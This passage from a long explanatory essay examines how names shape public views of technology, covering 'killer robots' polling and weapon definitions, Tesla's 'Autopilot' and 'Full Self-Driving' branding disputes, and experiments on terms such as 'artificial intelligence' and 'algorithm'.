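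Carpenter's survey is the better guide to how people react when they first hear of autonomous weapons, while Horowitz's experiment is the better guide to what may happen when a government argues for a particular one. Horowitz's question matters more to a campaign that hopes public opposition will last through a war, but his experiment presented mainly one side. In Chong and Druckman's work, strong arguments from opposite sides tended to offset each other, so a real debate about a weapon that saves soldiers but sometimes kills the wrong people might leave opinion close to where it started.

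### Which drone makes fewer mistakes?

Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues tested one of the missing arguments, the risk to civilians, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander has found a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between a drone whose human pilot decides which target to hit and one whose computer program decides without further human input. Participants said which drone the commander should use.

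In the group that got no information about accidents, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. A second group read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and their odds of choosing the autonomous one were twice as high, which works out to about 13 percent. A third group read that the human-piloted drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake. Their odds were about ten times those of the second group, which works out to around 60 percent. A larger safety advantage for the autonomous drone made no significant further difference, so a substantial minority preferred the human pilot even at a much greater risk to civilians.

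The 7 percent can't be compared directly with the 38 percent who supported autonomous weapons in Horowitz's survey. Rosendorf and colleagues made people choose between two ways of carrying out the same strike, while Horowitz asked whether they approved of the weapon itself. The shift is still striking, and a separate survey of 300 people helps explain it. Given no information, they put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the other. This distrust has some basis, since highly automated Patriot air defence systems have mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

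Accountability mattered less than campaigners might expect. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths didn't make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it. Evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition was limited.

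In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues asked the question in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. They again varied the targeting risk, and also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because Americans might approve of almost any weapon against terrorists. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded to risk in similar ways and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese participants were more supportive than the rest. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, by contrast, 60 percent of Chinese respondents opposed the weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans.

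By 2026 militaries were using AI for much more than autonomous drones. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The last use got the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale, which ran from 1 to 7, only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a "defense system" and "enemy units", and people might have been less willing to accept an attacking drone that hunts individuals.

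The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous weapon (−0.17). The moral objection behind the campaign's name therefore doesn't seem to turn people against military AI in general, and someone who opposes killer robots can still approve of software that finds targets for an air strike.

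### One weapon under four definitions

The Harpy is a small, uncrewed Israeli aircraft with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles for up to a few hours, scanning for radar signals, and when it detects one that matches its programming, it dives onto the radar and explodes. Nobody approves the particular target, and the crew can't call the Harpy off once it has found one.

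The US Department of Defense issued its definition in a directive two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, and revised it in 2023. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which includes the Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, covering weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. In its 2021 position, it adds that the user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This definition also covers the Harpy, because its crew know roughly where it will attack but not which radar it will hit.

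British military doctrine of 2017 defined autonomy much more narrowly. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action from several alternatives. The Harpy has no understanding of why its crew want the radar destroyed, so it would count as merely automated. Under this definition, Britain could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still keep every weapon it had or was likely to get soon. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. A British policy statement in 2022 instead rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

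In a paper for the 2018 UN talks, China proposed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human control for the whole of its task, be impossible to stop once started, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The Harpy meets the first and arguably the second and third, but not the last two, because it attacks only the types of radar it is programmed to attack and does not learn.

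| Definition | Main test | Does it cover the Harpy? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 and 2023 | Selects and engages targets after activation | Yes |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Selects targets and applies force without human intervention | Yes |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Understands higher-level intent | No |
| China, 2018 | Lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn | No |

A broad definition doesn't imply a strict policy. The American directive covers the Harpy but permits such weapons, subject to testing and, in some cases, approval by senior officials. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limits on the rest, so it would restrict the Harpy rather than prohibit it. China told the UN talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under China's definition,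 such a ban would still allow it to use the Harpys it bought from Israel in the 1990s.

### "Control" or "judgment"

If engineers gave the Harpy a camera and a radio link and required an operator to press a button to approve each dive, it would no longer select and attack targets by itself, so none of the four definitions would clearly cover it. But an operator who had to approve a new target every few seconds, with only a blurred image of each, might approve them all.

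The British organisation Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to deal with cases like this. The phrase shifts the debate from the machine to the person. In Jungherr and colleagues' summary, someone must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. Campaigners and many governments adopted the phrase.

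The United States prefers the wording of its own directive, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials argue that judgment is what matters and that people don't always need to control the weapon in flight. Nobody steers a homing missile after firing it, for example, but a person has decided where, when and why to fire it. The officials also say that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

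The two standards could lead to different judgments if the enemy moves a mobile radar into a hospital courtyard an hour after a crew launches a Harpy. An officer applying the American standard would ask whether the commander had good reason, at launch, to expect only military radars in the area. If so, the strike might meet the standard even though it hits the hospital. Someone applying "meaningful human control" would also ask whether anyone could have noticed the change and stopped the attack. The crew can't call the Harpy off once it has found its target, so the strike would probably fail that test unless strict limits on the area and the length of the flight counted as enough control.

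"Meaningful" and "appropriate" are both vague, which has helped each phrase win supporters. Governments that disagree about the Harpy can all endorse "meaningful" control, and the Pentagon can decide what is "appropriate" case by case. Governments at the UN talks avoided choosing between the two phrases in 2019, when they agreed on principles that refer to "human-machine interaction".

### Geneva and Shenzhen, November 2026

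Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have joined. It already contains the ban on blinding lasers. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and set up a formal expert group in 2016. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement.

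Before the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while acknowledging that others might view it less favourably.

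*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail the argument over words on the last night of the talks. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. Most countries had backed a legally binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, they first accepted an "instrument" that was presumed to become a protocol, and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both expressions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

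These substitutions mattered more than anything in the contest over "killer robots". A mandate to negotiate prohibitions would have committed governments to working on some kind of ban, whereas a mandate to elaborate an instrument by consensus lets them produce a list of good practices, or nothing. Russia raised the last objections, but according to Løvold, the United States had also helped weaken earlier drafts.

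Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in the same week. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", the Trump administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

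The second version requires much less. A general who orders an attack with a thousand Harpys is a human involved in launching the operation, even though nobody chooses the targets. The first version might require a person to approve each target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

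### What the name achieved

The term "killer robots" seems to have done little to change opinion. Most of Carpenter's respondents opposed the weapons under either name, and the campaign's own pollsters found majority opposition when they used the official term. The experiments that did change opinion told people about the weapon's advantages or accuracy.

The case that the name affected attention is stronger. Carpenter thought it had increased media coverage, and journalists still use it. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 had "AI killer robots" in its headline. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also used the term in its headline, with quotation marks around "killer robot". The campaign now has more than 250 member organisations. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only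 Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

Nobody can say how much of this the campaign owes to its name. Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams had run successful disarmament campaigns before and knew whom to approach. In spring 2013 a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, also called for a moratorium, using the drab phrase "lethal autonomous robotics", and governments put the subject on their agenda that November. A memorable name probably helped a well-connected campaign get into the news and recruit members, but it couldn't overcome a Russian veto.

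The name may also have had a drawback, because it directs attention to machines that act alone, while armed forces increasingly use AI to suggest targets that a person then approves. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that the United States chose targets this way in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. Such software is not a robot, and a treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention would not cover it. After the Geneva conference, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned about autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", a danger her organisation's name does not cover.

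## "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" as names for driver assistance

The carmaker Tesla chose names that encourage people to imagine its cars acting without human control, whereas drone makers and generals complained when people imagined this of their machines. Tesla introduced "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" in 2016 for systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises. Critics fear that the names make drivers trust the systems too much and stop watching the road. Public acceptance can be dangerous if it rests on a belief that the car can do something it can't.

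### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, divides driving automation into six levels according to how much of the driving the system does and what it leaves to a person.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
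| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and step in at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions and needs no rescue | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Level 2 systems, so if a lorry has stopped across the road and the software doesn't recognise it, the driver has to notice the lorry and brake. A Level 4 taxi may have nobody in the driver's seat, so its software has to avoid the collision without a driver's help.

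The level depends on this division of duties, not on how well the car drives. A Tesla that crosses a city without the driver intervening is still at Level 2, because Tesla requires the driver to watch throughout. After a month of faultless journeys, an owner may well find "Full Self-Driving" an accurate name and may be paying less attention.

SAE's standard J3016 advises against several popular terms. It discourages "self-driving" because people use it for a car with nobody in it, a car whose occupant isn't driving, and a car whose software does any part of the driving, which would include cruise control. It discourages "autonomous" because the word suggests a vehicle that governs itself, when even the most advanced ones follow their programming and their users' commands, and some depend on outside communications. It also discourages "driverless", "unmanned" and "robotic". The advice has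 no legal force, and California's statutes still define an "autonomous vehicle". SAE's level numbers are more exact, but few car buyers know what "Level 2" means.

### Five names over the telephone

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, tested what drivers infer from a product name. *What's in a name?* (2020) reports its nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random: Autopilot, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. They gave only the systems' names, without brands or descriptions (The Truth About Cars, *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game*, 2019).

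Drivers in the survey were most likely to think each behaviour was safe when the system was called "Autopilot". IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* found that 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, twice the share for the others. With about 800 answers per name, the 15-point gap for hands-off driving has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so chance can't explain it. The effect is much larger than any that researchers found for "drone" or "killer robots".

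The answers also had little to do with what the systems could do. Of the five, only Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving, on roads that Cadillac had mapped and with a camera checking the driver's eyes. Yet more people thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot, whose manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The institute's president says the manual's message "clearly hasn't reached everybody" (Insurance Journal, *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation*, 2019).

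It is less certain that the word itself was responsible. By 2018 Autopilot had been in the news for years, for fatal crashes and for the promises of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Interviewers didn't mention Tesla, but many drivers must have recognised the name Autopilot and answered from what they had heard about the cars. The modest names didn't prevent misunderstanding, since up to a third of drivers thought they could let go of the wheel with those systems.

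### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

Invented names avoid the reputations attached to real product names. Jeremy Singer and James Jenness used two in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of an American motoring organisation. The 90 participants received a short training on a Level 2 system, then all used it in the same car. Half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", in a training that stressed convenience and what the system could do, and the other half as "DriveAssist", in one that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility.

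Forty-two percent of the AutonoDrive group said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11 percent of the DriveAssist group. Each group had about 45 people, so the 31-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. The AutonoDrive group also felt more comfortable about eating or using a phone while the system was on, and more often expected it to prevent collisions that it could not.

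Singer and Jenness changed the name and the training together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Even when participants were asked how the name sounded, one group had already heard mostly good things about the system. The design does resemble a showroom, where a salesperson selling "Full Self-Driving" is unlikely to start with its limitations.

### From beliefs to crashes

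Neither study measured crashes. Someone who tells an interviewer that it is safe to take their hands off the wheel may never do so. Most people in the IIHS phone survey also had little or no experience with such systems.

A later IIHS survey, published in 2022, questioned about 600 regular users of driver assistance systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53 percent were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPilot Assist users. Super Cruise users were therefore more often overconfident than Autopilot users, even though "Super Cruise" suggests less automation. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and their experience of doing so probably influenced them more than the name did. Buyers of the three brands also differ in other ways, so the survey is weaker evidence about names than the telephone experiment,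 but it is closer to actual driving.

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. NHTSA criticised the name for suggesting that drivers were not in control, and noted that competitors used more cautious words such as "assist". But it also found that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak. Tesla had recalled more than two million American cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks, and had kept the name.

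In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver was using Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone when he crashed. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Such trust can come from the name, Musk's promises or months of trouble-free driving, and one can't tell from a court case how much each contributed. The ideal test would be to sell the same car with its driver-assistance system under two different names and compare the crashes, but manufacturers have little reason to do this.

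### Tesla's defence

Tesla has long justified "Autopilot" by comparison with aircraft. After German officials objected to the name in 2016, a spokesperson argued that "just as in an airplane", the system reduces the driver's workload when used properly, SiliconANGLE reported. The comparison is technically fair, since an aircraft's autopilot can hold a course and an altitude but pilots still have to monitor it. But pilots are trained to do this, and at cruising height they usually have time to deal with a fault, while a driver may have a second or two. The comparison is also reassuring only to people who know what an aircraft's autopilot does, and the IIHS answers suggest that many people expect more of it.

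Tesla also points to its written warnings. Drivers have to accept one on the car's screen before they can switch the system on, and the company tells them to be ready to take over at any moment. At a hearing described in Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers said these disclosures kept the advertising from being misleading. They added that "Full Self-Driving Capability" meant only that the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates.

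The warnings are a good answer to the telephone survey, which mostly reached people who had never seen them, but a weaker answer to a complaint about advertising, because a buyer sees the on-screen warning only after paying. The argument about the future is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's website, which from May 2021 described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", as quoted in California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

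Tesla also argued that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had given them "implicit approval" by doing nothing (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). It also claimed that the department was violating its right to free speech. American constitutional law doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the free speech argument depended on whether the names misled people, which was already in dispute.

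### The Munich case

Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, was among the first regulators to object to the name "Autopilot", but Tesla kept it. DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016) reports a letter in which the KBA called the name misleading and asked Tesla to remove it from future advertisements.

A private competition watchdog, the Wettbewerbszentrale, then sued Tesla over the Model 3's online order page. It objected to phrases including "Autopilot included" and "Full potential for autonomous driving", according to JD Supra's *Palo Alto, we have a problem*. In July 2020 a Munich regional court agreed that "Autopilot" suggested to ordinary buyers that the car could drive itself completely. The court banned the claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

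Tesla won most of its appeal in October 2021, though the ruling wasn't reported until the following summer. Loveday (2022) writes in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* that Tesla could keep the name because anyone who visited its website could learn that the cars were not fully autonomous. Tesla lost only on future features, for which it had to give an expected date instead of phrases like "coming soon". The two courts therefore differed mainly over whether small print can correct a name. IIHS's evidence supports the lower court on what a name suggests by itself, but it doesn't show what someone believes after reading a whole order page.

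### California bans misleading names

A 2022 California law, written by state senator Lena Gonzalez and in force since January 2023, forbids manufacturers and dealers from naming a partial automation feature, or describing it in marketing, in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. They must also give buyers a notice that explains what the feature can and can't do. The law doesn't list forbidden words, so whether it bars "Autopilot" depends on what a reasonable person would take the name to mean.

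The DMV was already pursuing Tesla over advertisements that predated the law. It accused the company of false advertising in 2022 and dates the accusations that went to trial to November 2023. In 2024 Tesla changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The added word indicates that drivers must supervise the system, but it fits poorly with "Full", which makes the name confusing.

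Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025 and issued her proposed decision on 20 November. She found the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to be "unambiguously false and counterfactual", as quoted by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. "Autopilot" has an accurate technical meaning, but Cox placed its use in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to an earlier report by Electrek (2026). The aviation analogy therefore did little to help Tesla, because a technically accurate term can still mislead consumers who understand it differently.

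Cox proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales licence.

Tesla met the deadline, and on 17 February the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would keep both licences. The department accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which keeps the two most contested words and adds a qualifier. Tesla also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and replaced the $8,000 purchase price of Full Self-Driving with a subscription of $99 a month, according to Particle.news'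 *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn False-Advertising Ruling on Autopilot, FSD*.

Tesla had sued to overturn the finding four days before the DMV's announcement. *Tesla sues Calif. DMV after agency called its autopilot deceptive marketing* (2026) reports that the company objected to the label "false advertiser" and argued that the department had never proved that customers believed the cars could drive without human oversight. A regulator's judgment of what a phrase is likely to convey is different evidence from a survey of what Tesla's customers understood it to mean. Electrek suspects that Tesla also sued because a formal finding of false advertising would help people who sue it over crashes and would embarrass a company whose value depends on robotaxis.

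Customers who say Tesla's advertising cheated them have had more difficulty than the DMV. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that had let thousands of Californian buyers sue together. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the case concerned Tesla's statement that its cars had all the hardware for full self-driving. The judges held that the buyers could not show they had all seen the statement, but did not decide whether it was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The court's reasoning would apply less well to a complaint about the name alone, because practically every buyer sees a product's name but may not see a sentence on a website.

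### "Tesla Assisted Driving"

Tesla changed the name more in Europe than in California because it needed Europe's permission to sell the system at all. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of tests. With its approval, RDW corrected what the product's name implies, stating that a car with FSD Supervised "is not self-driving".

*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a deal between Tesla and Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger. In talks that September, Tesla offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" and to limit how far it could exceed the speed limit. In return, Germany would support approval across the EU. On 6 October the ministry published a statement calling the old name misleading because the driver remains fully responsible, and within days Tesla's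 European websites were using the new one.

The new name is close to what SAE's engineers would recommend, but Lambert found that little else on the German page had changed. Tesla still promised that the car would drive its owner almost anywhere under supervision, and the page ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

Tesla's other concessions may matter more for safety than the new name. The company tightened its monitoring of drivers and reduced how far the system could exceed a posted speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent. Because these changes came with the new name, researchers won't be able to isolate the name's effect using European crash figures.

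As of 5 December 2026, nearly a dozen EU countries, most of them small, had approved Tesla's assisted driving system. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that governments will vote on 15 December and that France, an early critic, will vote in favour. EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. If the vote fails, the existing national approvals lapse. Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

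In April 2025, weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, Chinese officials told carmakers to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". Tesla had already removed "Full Self-Driving" from the product's Chinese name. It began sending the software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026.

Germany's 2016 request carried no penalty, and Tesla ignored it for ten years. Tesla changed the name when California could stop sales for a month and European governments could keep a product off the market.

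### Why Waymo stopped saying "self-driving"

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, had a better claim to the term "self-driving" than Tesla, because its taxis operate at Level 4 and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. But in January 2021 it announced that it would replace the term with "fully autonomous". It said some carmakers used "self-driving" for systems that needed a driver, which gave people a false impression and could lead to deaths. Waymo didn't name Tesla, but most readers probably understood the reference. It also renamed its public education campaign from "Let's Talk Self-Driving" to "Let's Talk Autonomous Driving".

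Waymo's announcement that it would replace "self-driving" with "autonomous" served its own interests as well as safety. If a supervised Tesla crashed and the press called it a self-driving car, Waymo's reputation could suffer for a product it didn't make. "Autonomous" was an odd choice, since SAE's standard also discourages that word and rivals can use it too. The researcher Liza Dixon had recently called exaggerating a vehicle's automation "autonowashing", and critics now make the same complaint about software sold as AI "agents". The public didn't adopt Waymo's change, and newspapers still call its taxis self-driving.

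Most Americans remain wary of such cars, whatever they are called. In a survey that the motoring organisation AAA published in February 2025, 13 percent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Nearly three quarters had heard of robotaxis, but 53 percent would not choose to ride in one. The term "self-driving vehicle" might make people think of a Waymo with no driver or a neighbour's Tesla, which require different kinds of trust. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) tries to avoid this confusion in its surveys by showing people a video about the levels of automation before asking what they think of each. As a result, its respondents know more about automation than most people who ride in a robotaxi.

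Opinion of robotaxis is more favourable where people see them every day. In San Francisco, a July 2025 poll by the local political group GrowSF found about two thirds of voters in favour of them, compared with 44 percent in September 2023. Waymo had changed its terminology well before the first poll, so the new word is unlikely to have caused the rise. In the two years between the polls, the city's voters had watched the cars and ridden in them. Cruise, a rival whose car dragged a pedestrian along a city street in October 2023, had also stopped operating there.

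## Experiments on the words used for AI

San Franciscans could judge robotaxis by riding in them. People have fewer chances to observe software that sorts job applications or rates employees' phone calls, and may know little about it beyond what an employer or a newspaper calls it. One report may call a program an "algorithm" and another "artificial intelligence". Critics worry most about anthropomorphic language, such as saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates". They argue that it makes people overestimate the software, and so rely on it too much or fear it for the wrong reasons.

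Experiments on the words used for AI seem to conflict. In one, changing the term for a program that rates employees made it seem one point fairer on a seven-point scale. In another, people who read seven or eight pages about AI came away with much the same views whether or not the text used anthropomorphic language.

### Ten terms without a description

*Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested ten terms that earlier researchers had used for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. The 397 participants in the first study, most of them in Britain, each saw one term with no description of what the software did. They rated the software from 1 to 5 on questions such as how complex it was and how much humans could control it.

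| Term | Complexity | Control by humans | Human-like qualities | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Machine learning | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Robot | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Decision support system | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
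| Automated system | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Technical system | 3.60 | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.88 |
| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Computer | 3.25 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |

About 40 people rated each term, so the gap between two terms has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" roughly half a point more complex than "automated system", "decision support system" or "computer". They thought humans could control a computer, a computer program and even a robot better than AI. They were also more willing to attribute intentions and beliefs to AI than to most of the other terms, though the average rating for AI was below the midpoint of 3.

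These differences partly reflect what the words mean. A computer is an object with an off switch, so someone who rates it as more controllable than "machine learning" may be right. The choice of term explained 44 percent of the variation in ratings of familiarity, but only 14 percent for control and 11 percent for complexity.

The same participants also judged whether their term would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference. The average rating for every term was within 0.14 points of the rating for AI, while the ratings for forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness differed by 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison with a person makes people treat all the terms as "not a human".

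### Who rates Chris's phone calls?

A second study, with 622 participants, measured the effect of the names more directly by using them in descriptions of a job. Some participants read about Chris, a factory worker who is told which machine part to check. Others read that Chris works in a call centre, where his performance is rated by analysing recordings of his calls. The decision came from either a human manager or software given one of six names. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted it to be good.

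| Who or what decides | Rating calls: fairness | Rating calls: trust | Assigning checks: fairness | Assigning checks: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
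| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

Participants considered the software that rated Chris's calls about a point fairer when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence", and trusted it about 1.1 points more. The margins of error are about 0.6 and 0.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. "Algorithm" also scored significantly higher than "artificial intelligence" on fairness and trust, and "robot" did on trust. The results for "algorithm" and "robot" are less convincing because the researchers compared five terms with "artificial intelligence" on three measures, and a few of 15 comparisons can be significant by chance.

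In the factory, the term "statistical model" came last on both fairness and trust, so no name was best for every use. Langer and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the word when software doing a job surprises or troubles them. The name may also have made little difference in the factory because almost everyone found the assignments fair.

Together, the two studies suggest that an impressive name does not necessarily win trust. "Artificial intelligence" had one of the highest competence ratings in the first study but was trusted least to judge Chris's calls in the second. The statistical model had the lowest competence rating but was the most trusted software. A company that advertises "AI" to impress customers may therefore be choosing the term its employees would least like to see in an appraisal. However, the studies had different participants, and the adjective "sophisticated"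 may have helped the statistical model.

The names had no significant effect on a third measure, procedural justice, which averages the answers to seven questions, such as whether Chris could appeal. Langer and colleagues think opposite effects on different questions may have cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that people can't tell from a name whether Chris could appeal.

The task mattered more than the name, as it did in the drone experiments. AI scored 2.6 points higher on fairness when it assigned checks than when it rated calls. For rating calls, the best and worst names were about one point apart, and software scored 1.8 to 2.8 points lower than a manager, depending on its name.

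Langer and colleagues took both scenarios from an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who used only the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between software and a manager in the factory. Langer's participants trusted the software significantly less than the manager under four of the six names, but not when it was called a "robot" or a "computer program". A researcher's choice of word could therefore determine whether an experiment seems to confirm Lee's result. But participants trusted the software 0.24 points less than the manager when it was called a "robot" and 0.44 points less when it was called AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

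### "Algorithm" and "chatbot"

What people say about trust may not match what they do, so Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, also measured how far people followed advice. They first asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under various names. The questions concerned stock prices, which have a correct answer, and romantic attraction, which depends more on feeling. In a second study, they randomly assigned 568 people to one name and one of the tasks.

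The standard measure, weight of advice, compares someone's estimate before and after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

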